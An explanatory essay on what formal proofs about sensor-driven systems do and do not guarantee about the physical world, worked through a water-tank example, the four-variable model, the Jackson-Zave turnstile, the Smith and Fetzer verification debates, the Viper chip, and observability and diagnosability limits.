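# Formal guarantees about sensor readings and formal guarantees about the world

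## What a formal guarantee can be about

A formal guarantee is a theorem that a system meets its specification whenever certain listed assumptions hold. The specification states precisely what the system must do or avoid, for instance that two aircraft must never come to the same point. A person or a program can check each step of the proof. Engineers want such proofs because they cover every case the assumptions allow, whereas tests cover only the cases somebody tried.

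A theorem covers only the quantities that appear in it. This causes little trouble for a program that sorts a list, since the list is inside the computer. But when a system acts through sensors, its computer holds instrument readings, while the people who rely on it care about the aircraft, road or tank being measured. A theorem about the readings can look almost the same on paper as one about the physical object, but the readings can satisfy the theorem even when something goes wrong with the object.

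### States, readings and estimates

The state is how things are in the world at a moment, whether or not anything measures it. For example, a tank holds 90 litres of water, or a car is two metres from a wall. A reading is the value that a sensor delivers to the system. It depends on the state but can differ from it. A controller has access only to readings. In the formalism of *A Framework for Decision-Theoretic Planning I* (2013), a robot can base its actions on what it senses and remembers, but not directly on what is true in the world.

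Sakçak, Shell and O'Kane (2025), in *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks*, define these words mathematically. Their robot has a set of states, a set of actions and a set of observations, their term for readings. One function gives the states that may follow each state and action. Another gives the observations that the sensor may deliver for each such move. Both functions may allow several outcomes, so the model can include slipping wheels and sensor errors. A run of the robot is an endless sequence of state, action, observation, state, action, observation, and so on. The robot itself generally has access only to the actions and observations.

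Together the two functions make up a world model, a mathematical description of how the state changes and how it produces readings. With a rule for choosing actions, the model describes a closed loop in which the rule uses a reading to choose an action, the action changes the state of the world, and the new state produces the next reading.

The state estimate, which comes between readings and states, is a value or set of values for the state that the system computes from its readings. Sakçak and colleagues use the set of all states that fit the history so far. Suppose a gauge errs by at most 2 litres and reads 90, so the tank holds between 88 and 92 litres. An inlet then opens and adds at most 3 litres, which widens the range to 88–95. The gauge now reads 94, which on its own would allow 92–96, so the new estimate is the overlap of the two ranges, 92–95. Other designs keep probabilities instead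 of a set. In *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2023), each water tank has a true level, a noisy perceived level and a Bayesian filter, a standard method for turning noisy readings into probabilities. The controller fills tanks according to the estimates, but the safety property is that no tank runs empty or overflows.

An estimate is still computed from readings, so the range 92–95 contains the true level only if the gauge and the inlet behave as the world model describes.

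This makes it easy to misread a formula. "The level is always under 100" could be a claim about the water, the gauge or the range in the computer's memory. Sakçak and colleagues point out that a formula about the true state and one about the robot's belief can be identical symbol for symbol, differing only in how each symbol is tied to the robot's run. They also show that the choice limits which tasks can be specified. For example, a robot in a corridor of ten cells might have a sensor that gives the distance to the left wall, but sometimes with the wrong sign. "A negative reading appears at some point" is a valid task over readings, but no formula about positions can express it, because the positions are the same whichever sign appears. If the robot has no sensor, "visit the leftmost cell" is a simple condition on states, but no condition on the robot's actions and readings matches it. A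 robot that starts in the leftmost cell and one that starts next to it can make the same moves, with only the first having visited the leftmost cell.

### A tank with a gauge

A small example shows both kinds of guarantee. A tank starts with less than 100 litres of water and must stay below that limit. Its gauge is off by at most 2 litres. At each step, a controller reads the gauge and may open the inlet only if the reading is under 95 litres. Each opening adds at most 3 litres, and water enters only through the inlet. In what follows, x is the number of litres in the tank and r is the reading at the start of a step.

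The guarantee about readings is that *whenever r is 95 or more, the inlet is shut*. The proof takes one line, because the controller opens the inlet only when r is under 95. It doesn't involve the water or use the 2-litre bound. Strictly, even "shut" here means the command that the controller sends, since a proof about the program cannot rule out a jammed valve.

*Guarantee about states: the tank always holds less than 100 litres.* Suppose the tank is under 100 at the start of a step. If the inlet stays shut, the level does not rise. If the inlet opens, then

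- r < 95, by the controller's rule;
- x ≤ r + 2 < 97, by the bound on the gauge;
- the level after the opening is at most x + 3, which is less than 100.

Either way the tank is under 100 when the next step begins, and so on for ever.

In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) set out the standard argument, which is to show that a condition holds at the start, that every step preserves it, and that it implies safety. They call such a condition an inductive invariant. Here the invariant is "under 100 litres".

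The second line, x ≤ r + 2, is the only step in the proof that relates the gauge reading to the amount of water in the tank. A premise like this, which limits how far readings may differ from the actual state, is a sensing assumption. The proof leaves no room for a larger error, because 95 + 2 + 3 is exactly 100. If the gauge can be off by 2.5 litres, the theorem no longer holds, since the tank may contain 97.4 litres at a reading of 94.9, and one opening would bring it to 100.4.

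Published proofs have the same structure. *Measuring Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems under Sensor Attacks* (2024) models a tank of salt water with separate variables for the physical and sensed amounts of salt. The controller runs fresh inflow when the sensed amount is 25 pounds or more, and an attacker can shift the reading by up to 3 pounds. One part of the proof covers the case where the physical amount stays above 28 pounds. No attack within the bound can then bring the reading below 25, so the inflow stays on.

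### The gauge sticks

Suppose the first tank's gauge sticks at 60 when the tank holds 60 litres. Suppose also that each opening of the inlet delivers the full 3 litres and nobody draws any water off. The controller receives a reading under 95 at every step, so it opens the inlet every time.

| Openings so far | Reading | Litres in the tank | Gauge error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 1 | 60 | 63 | 3 |
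| 12 | 60 | 96 | 36 |
| 13 | 60 | 99 | 39 |
| 14 | 60 | 102 | 42 |

The tank passes 100 litres on the fourteenth step. The guarantee about readings remains true throughout, because it only covers what happens at readings of 95 or more, and the sensor never gives one.

The guarantee about states also remains true. It covers tanks whose gauges err by at most 2 litres, and this tank's gauge exceeded that limit after a single opening, thirteen steps before the overflow. Rechecking the proofs would reveal no mistake in logic.

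Parnas and Madey (1995), in *Functional documents for computer systems*, make this consequence explicit in their definition of acceptable software. They write m for the quantities that the user wants measured, i for the values in the computer's input registers, o for the values in its output registers and c for the quantities that the system is meant to control. Five relations connect them. IN pairs each m with the inputs that working instruments could deliver, and it allows several because instruments are imprecise. SOF describes the software, OUT the output devices, NAT the constraints of nature and REQ the behaviour that the user permits. Software is acceptable if, for all values of m, i, o and c,

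IN(m, i) and SOF(i, o) and OUT(o, c) and NAT(m, c) together imply REQ(m, c).

In the tank example, IN is the 2-litre bound. A stuck gauge makes IN false, and an implication with a false premise is true, so the controller counts as acceptable even while the tank overflows. Parnas and Madey accept this because, they argue, nobody can require software to meet the system's requirements when a device is broken. As a partial remedy, they suggest "fail-soft" specifications, which add implications with a weaker IN that describes the broken device and a weaker REQ that describes what the user will then accept.

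How much a remedy helps depends on the rest of the world model. In this model, fourteen identical readings after fourteen openings do not expose the fault, because an opening that adds "at most 3 litres" may add none, so an estimate that starts from the reading of 60 stays at 58–62 for ever. If the engineers also know that each opening adds at least 1 litre, the bottom of the range rises by a litre per opening, and at the fifth opening no level fits the readings. The controller could shut the inlet then, with 75 litres in the tank. The same check would come too late for a gauge that stuck at 94, since two openings take that tank to 100.

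Gauges sometimes stick. *Buncefield*, an account by British regulators (the Competent Authority) of the explosion at an oil depot in December 2005, describes a tank whose level display stopped rising at 03:05 while petrol kept flowing in. Three alarms depended on that reading, which stayed too low to set them off. A separate high-level switch also failed, and by 05:37 petrol was spilling from the vents in the tank's roof.

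### From the model to the tank

The proof about the tank is arithmetic and does not establish anything about the actual water. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which deals with binding commitments for AI agents, repeats an observation it credits to Smith (1985) that a proof relates a system to someone's model of that system. By this account, no proof can establish whether the model fits the world. The paper's own example has no physical sensor. A record may show a payment within budget without establishing that the service charged no additional fees. The record corresponds to the gauge, and the money that left the account corresponds to the water.

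Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, gives three descriptions that can justify applying the theorem to a real tank. The requirement R is a condition on the environment that the customer wants to make true. The specification S is a condition only on what the machine and the environment share, such as a sensor's output or a motor switch. The environment assertion E describes how the environment behaves whatever the machine does. The engineer must show that R follows from E and S together.

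Jackson's example is a lift. As the car rises towards a floor, a sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below it, and once the motor is off the car rises another 8 inches and halts. A machine that switches the motor off as soon as the sensor comes on will therefore stop the car a quarter of an inch below the floor, although the machine has no direct access to the car's position. In the tank, R is "under 100 litres", S is "do not open at 95 or more", and E holds the bounds on the gauge and the inlet. Jackson notes that E can prove false when engineers mispredict how the environment will behave. (His "specification" is narrower than the usual one. Sakçak and colleagues, for instance, allow a specification to describe states as well as readings.)

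Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, state the step from model to world as a general rule. They distinguish four things:

- w, the real system: the steel tank, its valve and its gauge;
- e, the conditions it meets in operation, such as heat or dirt on the float;
- m, the model: the arithmetic of x and r;
- x, the material that designers used beforehand, such as a calibration log for the gauge (this x has nothing to do with the level of the tank).

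An abstract guarantee Ĝ is a property of the model and the design material, and mathematics alone can establish it. An operational guarantee G is a falsifiable statement about the real system in its real conditions. An assumption A is a statement about all four together, and it must be possible for it to be true and possible for it to be false. The transfer rule is

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (w, e, m, x ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G),

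where ⊨ means "satisfies". If the abstract guarantee holds of the model, and the assumptions hold of the deployed system and its match with the model, then the operational guarantee holds of the deployed system. If the assumptions fail, the theorem remains a theorem about m.

Most of the difficulty lies in deciding which assumptions are enough, which the rule leaves open. There is always some assumption A that makes the implication true. Assuming "this tank never overflows" would make it true, but the proof would then contribute nothing. A useful assumption is one that somebody can check without already knowing whether the guarantee holds. When Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers, they left out statements such as "the environment behaves reasonably", which no observation could contradict.

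Their headings for the rest work well as a checklist for the tank. *Sensing* covers the 2-litre bound and delay, because a reading taken before the previous opening could be 3 litres out of date. *State envelope* covers the starting level. *Actuation* covers the valve, which must close on command and pass no more than 3 litres. *Timing* requires a fresh reading before every opening. *Model validity* requires that the tank have no second pipe. The short proof above relied on all of these, but its opening description stated only some of them.

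### Three cases

Guarantees for systems with sensors fall into three cases, and the tank supplies an example of each.

A **guarantee about readings** has a specification that mentions only readings or values inside the computer, such as the rule that the inlet command is "shut" when the reading is 95 or more. Theorems about state estimates are also guarantees about readings, unless a premise relates the estimate to the actual state. Such a guarantee can be useful because it rules out a class of programming errors, but it puts no limit on the actual water level.

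A **conditional guarantee about states** has a specification about the world and assumes something about the sensors. For example, it might guarantee that the volume is under 100 litres if the gauge errs by at most 2 litres. This theorem is true whether the gauge on site is new, fouled or missing.

A **supported guarantee about states** is the same theorem together with evidence that its assumption holds for the system in use. This evidence is a reason to believe that the second condition in the transfer rule is met, and so to believe something about the tank. For the gauge, it might be a comparison with a dipstick at twenty levels, a second gauge of another make, or a maintenance record that shows how often gauges of this type stick.

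The assumptions behind a formal guarantee can have stronger or weaker support, and some of that support can be further proofs. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* describes deployments whose assumptions follow from guarantees that come with the software modules they use, so nobody has to establish them again. Those guarantees have premises of their own, and for a gauge the chain ends at a float in a tank, which someone has to inspect. Proofs that rest on such an inspection do not turn it into a proof. Similarly, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) states that setting a safety monitor's alarm thresholds from calibration data does not turn them into formal guarantees. A dipstick test from last spring is good evidence about a gauge unless the gauge has begun to stick since, in which case the evidence is weak.

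## Whether a program proof says anything about the world

A sensing assumption can fail while every instrument works. On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, indicated that a large number of Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. In fact the moon had risen, and the radar was picking up its own signals reflected from it. The people who assessed the alarm did not act on it, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, asks whether a proof that the warning program was correct would have prevented the mistake, and answers that it would not. (He takes the incident from a 1972 book that cites newspaper reports.)

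### Program, model and world

Smith argues that designers start from a model of the part of the world that a program will deal with, and that every model leaves things out. For example, some traffic lights find waiting vehicles with metal detectors under the road, which often miss bicycles because they contain too little iron. A proof that the lights turn green for every vehicle detected would not show that they turn green for a cyclist the detectors missed.

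Smith's diagram places the model between the program and the world. Designers write both the program and its specification in terms of the model. A proof of correctness shows that any system that obeys the program satisfies the specification. It therefore compares two descriptions of the same kind, and Smith would call the result "relative consistency" instead of correctness. The proof does not examine the relationship between the model and the world, and in his view nobody has a theory of that relationship. Simulation has the same limit, since engineers build the simulator from the model. Only use in the real setting tests how the model relates to the world. Smith hopes that the missile defence system the United States was planning in 1985 will never be tested in this way.

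A specification can also leave out part of what its author wants. Smith imagines a program that must split a number C into A and B so that A × B = C. A program that always answers 1 and C meets this specification. If the author then rules out 1, the answers −1 and −C still pass. The model of arithmetic is correct in this case, unlike the model at Thule, which did not allow for radar echoes from the moon.

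Smith also describes how designers drift from guarantees about states to guarantees about internal values. Because human operators are hard to model, designers specify the system relative to what the operators do, which pushes them towards internal events. They end up proving that the system will raise a certain line by 3 volts, when everyone wants it to launch a missile only if the attack is real.

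In *Limiting Program Verification*, Ladkin (1996) objects to Smith's more sweeping remarks about abstraction. He argues that a description can leave things out and still be exactly true. "My jacket is red" is no less true for omitting the jacket's size. He adds that if people could access the world only through models, they could never tell whether a model fitted anything. Since they can tell, they can sometimes describe the world directly in the specification. Some requirements are also purely mathematical, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers. For these, a proof can cover everything the user wants, as long as the hardware works. These objections are good, but Ladkin accepts that there may be no precise way to establish that a missile-warning system or a drug dispenser, both of which have sensors, does what its users intend.

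### The dispute over Fetzer

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) doubted program proofs before Smith did. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, they argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other mathematicians read its proof, retell it and use it in their own work. They thought nobody would do that for a 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program, and concluded that it was impossible to verify any system large and flexible enough for real tasks.

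That conclusion has not held up. *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (Paulson, 2025) describes seL4, an operating-system kernel verified in all its functions. But De Millo and colleagues made two other points that do not depend on the size of programs. A requirement begins as an informal wish, so the step from it to a formal text must also be informal. They also feared that designers who trusted a proof would remove safeguards. Their example was Euclid, a programming language intended for verified programs, whose designers made no special provision for handling run-time errors because verified programs should not have any. In the tank example, this would mean removing the separate high-level switch because somebody had proved the controller correct.

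The philosopher James Fetzer (1988) went further in *Program verification*. He argued that algorithms are logical structures and suit deductive proof, whereas programs are causal models of those structures and do not. He wrote that verification was "not even a theoretical possibility" as a completely reliable way to guarantee how programs perform.

The claim that a program proof establishes nothing about the world has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that no proof bears on a physical machine, because proofs concern abstract objects. The weak version is that a proof bears on a physical machine only through premises it does not prove. The recent dispute over proofs for AI systems involves both versions.

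Fetzer's critics attacked the strong claim. In *Editorial Process Verification*, ten computer scientists (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989) called his target a straw man. They said that researchers in the field did not promise an absolute guarantee about hardware and had carefully described the limits of their proofs. Fetzer's printed reply comes close to the weak claim. He distinguished "absolute" verification, which is conclusive but does not apply to causal systems, from "relative" verification, which applies to them but is not conclusive. He also denied having called verification useless. Yet Barwise reports in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* that, in the same issue of the journal, Fetzer accepted as reasonable a summary of his position as holding that efforts to guarantee the reliability of programs were fruitless.

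To show that people held the view he was attacking, Fetzer cited the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who had written that pure deduction from a program's text could in principle reveal all the consequences of executing it. Barwise quoted the same sentence, and a reader, Richard Dudley, pointed out that the quotation left out the words "in any given environment". Barwise replied that the missing words leave the question open, because "environment" can mean the actual surroundings of a physical computer or a mathematical description of them. Fetzer is right that the proof is impossible if the word means the actual surroundings, but a proof based on the description is possible, and its usefulness depends on how accurate the description is.

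The strong claim goes too far, because the same reasoning would rule out every use of mathematics in engineering. Paulson replies to Fetzer that Newton's propositions are also theorems about a model, and they were accurate enough to land people on the moon. Barwise describes applied mathematics as conditional statements. If the model fits the thing, the theorem holds of the thing. There is usually no way to prove that the model fits, but there can be good evidence that it does. He thinks the evidence is better than average for computers, because people build them and understand them fairly well.

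Modeling a computer's surroundings is much harder than modeling the computer itself. Barwise therefore separates program correctness, which needs a model of the computer, from computer system correctness, which also needs a model of the environment and the users. He traces many so-called bugs to a mismatch between the environment designers had in mind and the one the computer actually operates in.

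Paulson argues that Fetzer's point applies only to people who want to give up testing, and the seL4 developers still test. They test code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations that the proof does not cover, the kernel's speed and its behaviour with other software. They also test verified code to confirm that its interface is what they intended. Paulson reports that bugs do not seem to appear in verified code. In CompCert, a C compiler, researchers found them in the unverified parts.

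This is good evidence that proofs about programs also hold for the machines that run them. It supports Barwise's favourable view of computer models but has no bearing on whether a gauge sticks.

### What was proved of the Viper chip

Viper was a microprocessor that a British defence laboratory designed for safety-critical uses such as civil aviation and nuclear plant control. Its makers sold it as a verified chip. In 1989, Cohn, the mathematician who did the proofs, explained in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* how far they fell short of verifying the chip.

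Viper's designers described it at several levels, from an abstract account of what each instruction does down to the circuit. A proof could then show that each lower level correctly implemented the one above it.

| Level | What it describes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level specification | The effect of each instruction on memory and visible registers | The standard for the levels below |
| Major-state model | The sequence of events that carries out an instruction | Proved to match the top level |
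| Block model | Units such as the arithmetic unit, and the data that passes between them | Behaviour derived, comparison with the top level unfinished |
| Gate-level circuit | Logic gates | Checked by a simulation method, no formal proof |
| The chip | – | Not something a proof can be about |

Even the finished proof covered little. Both descriptions used the same symbol for the arithmetic unit, so the proof did not cover how Viper adds or compares numbers. The top-level specification did not mention resetting the chip, so no proof against it could reveal a fault in the reset. The analysis of the block model also assumed that nobody reset the machine during an instruction. Advertisements nevertheless promised "a proof that the chip conforms to" the formal specification.

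The errors Cohn found were in the formal descriptions. The top-level specification and the major-state model both contained minor mistakes that did not appear in the manufactured chips. She had also swapped two line names when she translated the designers' diagram of the block model into logic. The faulty version produced plausible results for some time, until she noticed the mistake by chance inspection, not through the proof. The manufacturers seem to have worked from different documents, so an error in the verified text may not appear in the chips, and the chips may have errors even if the text is correct.

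From this Cohn concludes that neither a device nor an intention can be verified. A proof relates a description of the intention to a description of the device, and nobody can check by logic whether either description matches what it describes. This is the weak claim, made by someone who did the proofs and wanted the research to continue. Her case also extends the claim, because it identifies a gap at each end of the proof. The gap between the chip and its description narrows as the description becomes more detailed, while the gap between the intention and the specification narrows when the specification is short and clear enough for the designers to read.

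Ladkin suggests putting the unproved premise into the specification. If P is what the system must do, engineers can instead prove "either the hardware has failed or P". If P turns out false, they then know that the hardware has failed and that they need a hardware engineer, not the programmers. The same method works for a sensor, where the specification becomes "either the gauge is off by more than 2 litres or the tank holds less than 100 litres". This prevents anyone from quoting the theorem without its condition, but it does not make the gauge more accurate.

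### Coins, pushes and people

Requirements engineers study how to get from what a customer wants to what a machine must do. Their answer to the problem is a rule about which statements a proof must connect:

W, S ⊢ R,

where ⊢ means that the right-hand side follows logically from the left. R and S are the requirement and the machine specification of Jackson's lift example, and W, the domain knowledge, is what he called E.

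Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, apply the rule to a zoo turnstile. A visitor puts a coin in a slot and pushes a barrier to a middle position, from which it turns by itself and moves the visitor inside. The machine is a small computer that detects coins and pushes and can send signals to lock or unlock the barrier. It cannot detect entries, but the zoo's main requirement is that the number of entries must never exceed the number of coins inserted.

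The derivation replaces entries, step by step, with events at the boundary of the machine.

1. Pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push. This is domain knowledge, and it implies that entries ≤ pushes.
2. It is therefore enough to ensure that pushes ≤ coins. This is stricter than the requirement, but the machine cannot stop an entry once the push has happened.
3. The machine cannot make visitors pay, so it has to prevent pushes. By a second piece of domain knowledge, nobody can push the barrier while it is locked, provided that the machine sends its unlock and lock signals in turn.
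4. When pushes equal coins, the barrier must be locked before the next push. Hydraulic damping puts at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 more pass before another push. The machine therefore has 760 milliseconds.

The resulting specification requires the machine to alternate its signals. The machine must never unlock a locked barrier while pushes equal coins, and it must lock an unlocked barrier within 760 milliseconds when pushes and coins become equal. It may use the delay to wait for another coin, which would make locking unnecessary. To protect visitors who have paid, the machine must not lock the barrier while coins exceed pushes, and must unlock it within 250 milliseconds if it is locked at such a time. Jackson and Zave describe their steps as too informal to count as a full proof, particularly the steps about visitors who have paid.

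The specification alone guarantees only how commands relate to readings. Only the domain knowledge connects it to visitors, and somebody can check that knowledge at the zoo. Suppose the damper wears out and two visitors push half a second apart after a single coin. A machine that locks the barrier 700 milliseconds after the first push meets its specification, but the second visitor gets in without paying. A premise about the world also failed in the 1993 landing accident at Warsaw.

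The rule has a gap that the proof cannot show. Jackson and Zave tie each formal term to the world with a "designation", an informal description that lets people recognise the event. They describe entering as a visitor pushing the barrier fully home and so gaining entry. Somebody who climbs over the barrier does not do this, so the formal count of entries stays at or below the count of coins while a person who has not paid is inside the zoo. Tying terms to the world is the informal step that De Millo and colleagues pointed out. Choosing different terms can change where that step occurs, but cannot eliminate it. Siegel (2024), in *Model of Jackson-Zave Turnstile Example*, uses sets of people who have pushed and people who have entered, which at least makes it possible to state that a person entered without pushing.

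The rule also changes what Smith's example shows. Suppose the specification at Thule had been "raise the alarm when the echoes match a certain pattern". A program could have met it on the night of the moonrise and still raised a false alarm, and the proof would not have exposed the problem, as Smith expected. Proving the requirement "raise the alarm only if missiles are coming" would have needed a premise such as "only missiles produce echoes that match the pattern". Logic alone would not have shown that this premise was false, but it would have been written down, so an astronomer could have checked it.

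No method ensures that people will recognise a false premise, or that a requirement includes everything they care about. Smith gives the example of a contract for a refrigerator, which may specify the temperature, power and cost without ruling out a refrigerator that flings objects at whoever opens the door.

### The input relation

Early in the turnstile derivation, Jackson and Zave treat a push as a single event shared by the turnstile and the machine. This implicitly assumes that the machine never misses a push or registers one late. They consider the assumption reasonable for a turnstile. Where a delay in sensing matters, they would treat the wiring as part of the environment and give the events at its two ends separate names.

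The four-variable model of Parnas and Madey always makes that separation, since m and c stand for quantities in the world, and i and o for values in the computer. For the turnstile, m can be the actual coins and pushes, i the coins and pushes the computer registers, o its lock and unlock signals, and c the position of the lock and the resulting entries. The model fits the rule W, S ⊢ R, with W consisting of IN, OUT and NAT, which describe the instruments, the output devices and nature; S being SOF, the software description; and R being REQ, the behaviour the user permits.

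IN is the sensing assumption, and a small change to the turnstile shows how much depends on it. Suppose the sensor can miss up to k pushes in a day but never reports a push that did not happen. IN then includes

pushes ≤ registered pushes + k.

The software can only ensure that registered pushes ≤ coins, so the most that anyone can prove is

entries ≤ pushes ≤ registered pushes + k ≤ coins + k.

If k is 0, this is the original requirement. If k is 5, up to five people a day may get in free. If k has no limit, we can conclude nothing about entries. The software and the proof that it meets its specification are the same in all three cases. A delay has a similar effect. If a push takes 100 milliseconds to register, the machine has 660 milliseconds left to lock the barrier. The zoo can estimate k only by having somebody count at the turnstile.

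REQ involves only m and c, not i or o. According to van Schouwen, Parnas and Madey, in *Documentation of requirements for computer systems*, the same requirements can therefore serve whether engineers build the system from a computer or from relays and analogue parts. For the same reason, the user's needs still apply when the inputs carry no information.

Teaching slides from the University of Limerick include a story about an aircraft whose software switched to a second altimeter if the first gave unreasonable readings. The programmer did not know what to display if both were broken, so he asked a pilot for the average altitude of a flight and had the program display that number. The program should have flashed the signal to pull up. Pilots had to learn to climb if the average altitude stayed on the display for more than a few seconds.

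## What sensor readings can and cannot settle

If the programmer's two broken altimeters gave the same readings at every height, no program could have displayed the right height every time. The same limit applies to every method that works from readings, whether a person wrote the rule or a neural network learned it.

### Two histories with the same readings

A rule for choosing actions can use the readings so far, its own earlier actions and perhaps some random numbers. If two histories of the world produce the same readings at every step, the rule starts with the same input in both and chooses the same action. Its records therefore still match at the next step, so it chooses the same action again, and so on. Such histories are indistinguishable to the rule, however much memory or computing power it has. If the rule uses random numbers, the two histories lead to the same probabilities of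 actions instead of the same actions.

In one history, the tank starts with 60 litres, its gauge sticks at that reading, and the fourteenth opening of the inlet causes an overflow. In the other, the tank also starts with 60 litres and the gauge works, but the supply pipe is blocked, so opening the inlet adds nothing. Once the engineers admit that the gauge may stick, their world model allows both histories. The gauge reads 60 litres throughout both, so a controller that makes the fourteenth opening when the pipe is blocked, where it does no harm, will also make it when the gauge is stuck.

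The controller could still keep the tank safe by stopping early in both cases. It cannot treat the two cases differently, but this matters only if they call for different actions. Lin and Wonham (1988) turned this into an exact condition in *On observability of discrete-event systems*. They model a system as sequences of events, such as "a vehicle enters section 1". A supervisor can forbid some of the events, and its sensors report some of them. The specification K contains the sequences that the engineers want to allow and all the beginnings of those sequences.

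K is *observable* if there are no two sequences u and v in K, identical as far as the sensors report, and no event σ such that

- u followed by σ is in K, and
- v followed by σ is possible but is not in K.

In the plainer terms of *On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems* (Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis, 2018), K is *observable* if any two sequences that look the same to the supervisor require the same control actions. K is *controllable* if the supervisor never needs to forbid an event it cannot forbid. Lin and Wonham proved that a supervisor that produces exactly K exists if and only if K is controllable and observable.

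The argument about indistinguishable histories is one half of the proof. The other half uses a supervisor that allows an event whenever some sequence in K fits the reports so far and stays in K after that event. Observability ensures that every other sequence in K that fits the reports also stays in K if that event occurs.

Ramadge and Wonham (1989), in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, give an example with two vehicles on a one-way track from station A to station B. The track has four sections, and the vehicles must never be in the same section at the same time. Some junctions have stoplights and some have detectors, but no detector reports a vehicle's move from section 1 to section 2. After vehicle 2 leaves A, the reports are therefore the same whether it is in section 1 or section 2, but vehicle 1 may follow only if vehicle 2 is in section 2. The specification "allow everything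 except two vehicles in one section" is therefore not observable, and no supervisor can produce exactly that behaviour.

The supervisor that Ramadge and Wonham compute is more cautious. If vehicle 2 starts first, vehicle 1 waits at A until vehicle 2 enters section 4. The desired behaviour has 30 states and the supervised behaviour has 26. Some of this caution comes from their method, which never uses a stoplight at a junction where no detector reports crossings. *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (Cai, Zhang and Wonham, 2013) removes that restriction and obtains more permissive supervisors, including one for a guideway. Some caution is unavoidable, because no detector reports when vehicle 2 leaves section 1.

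### Faults that show and faults that never do

Sometimes the question is only whether an error has occurred. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, uses four small systems to show how the answer can vary. Each system sends a signal, p or r, at every step. An error may occur once, and the observer receives only the signals. Until an error occurs, the signal is always p.

| System | Signals from the error onwards | When an observer can be sure of the error |
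|---|---|---|
| S₁ | p, p, then r for ever | Two steps later |
| S₂ | p for ever | Never |
| S₃ | One blank step, then p for ever | At once |
| S₄ | p for any number of steps, then r for ever | Eventually, with no deadline |

In S₁ the first r proves that an error has occurred, because no error-free run contains one. In S₂ a run with an error and a run without one produce the same readings forever, so an alarm that sounds in one also sounds in the other. In S₄ an error always shows in the readings eventually, but for any deadline there is a run in which it shows later.

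A system is *diagnosable* with delay D if, D steps after any error, every run that fits the signals so far contains an error. Bollig proves that this fails exactly when there are two runs such that

- one has an error at some step k,
- the other has no error up to step k + D, and
- their signals agree up to step k + D.

If such a pair exists, no alarm can be both on time and free of false alarms, since it would have to be on in one run and off in the other after the same signals. If no such pair exists, an alarm can sound as soon as every run that fits the signals contains an error. It will then never be false and never be more than D steps late. So a correct alarm exists exactly when the system is diagnosable.

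The usual definition of diagnosability, which does require a fixed limit on the delay, comes from work in the 1990s on heating and ventilation. According to Lafortune and colleagues, the faults included stuck valves and failed pumps. Faulty parts were hard to reach, and there were few sensors. In their main example, engineers had to infer the fault from a flow sensor and a pump pressure sensor. A later method tests for diagnosability by running two copies of the model side by side and searching for a faulty run and a fault-free run with the same signals. It runs in time polynomial in the size of the model, so designers can often check whether their sensors are sufficient before building anything.

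Whether a fault can be diagnosed depends on the world model as much as on the sensors. A tank behaves like S₂ if its gauge may stick and its inlet may add nothing, but a stuck gauge can be detected if the engineers know that each opening of the inlet adds at least 1 litre. Such assumptions have to be true. In the alarm for S₁, r counts as proof of an error only because the model contains no other cause of r. If a loose wire can also produce r, the alarm may be false even though the theorem is correct. A diagnosable fault may also show too late to prevent harm, as with the gauge that stuck at 94.

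### Readings that differ a little

Real sensors are noisy, so the readings from two different states usually overlap in part. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit that covers these cases. It applies to any rule for admitting actions, including the gates engineers place between a learned controller and a machine.

Take two possible states, x and x′, and an action that is safe in x but unsafe in x′. Three numbers matter:

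- α is an upper limit on the chance that the rule admits an unsafe action when the state is x′.
- β is the chance that the rule refuses the safe action when the state is x.
- δ is the total-variation distance between what the rule receives in x and what it receives in x′.

A rule can test conditions such as "the reading is under 95". Each condition has a probability in x and a probability in x′, and δ is the largest difference between the two over all such conditions. It is 0 if the readings have the same distribution in both states, and 1 if the state can always be determined from the reading.

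The theorem states that **α + β + δ ≥ 1**. The proof has three steps.

1. In state x, the rule admits the action with probability 1 − β.
2. Whether the rule admits it depends only on what the rule receives and on any random numbers it draws. The probability can therefore differ by at most δ between the two states, so in x′ the rule admits the action with probability at least 1 − β − δ.
3. In x′ the action is unsafe, so this probability is at most α. Hence 1 − β − δ ≤ α, which rearranges to the theorem.

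Suppose the engineers accept a risk of 0.01 and the distance δ is 0.1. Then β is at least 1 − 0.01 − 0.1 = 0.89, so the rule must refuse the safe action at least 89% of the time. If δ is 0, it must refuse at least 99% of the time. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that this case is a statistical form of the condition from 1988. They add a lower bound on how often the rule must refuse the safe action when the readings carry some information.

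A tank with a bad gauge shows what a distance of 0.1 means in practice. Suppose the tank holds either 96 or 98 litres and the next opening adds exactly 3, which is safe at 96 but causes an overflow at 98. The gauge's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8 litres, so δ is about 0.1 for a single reading. If the errors are independent, the controller can average several readings before it decides. The table gives the results for α = 0.01.

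| Readings averaged | δ | Least possible refusals at 96 litres, by the theorem | Refusals by the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 89% | 98% |
| 16 | 0.38 | 61% | 91% |
| 100 | 0.79 | 20% | 43% |
| 400 | 0.99 | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The best rule opens the inlet only when the average is below a certain threshold. Its refusals exceed the theorem's minimum in every row. Because the theorem gives only a minimum, it can make a task look easier than it is but never harder.

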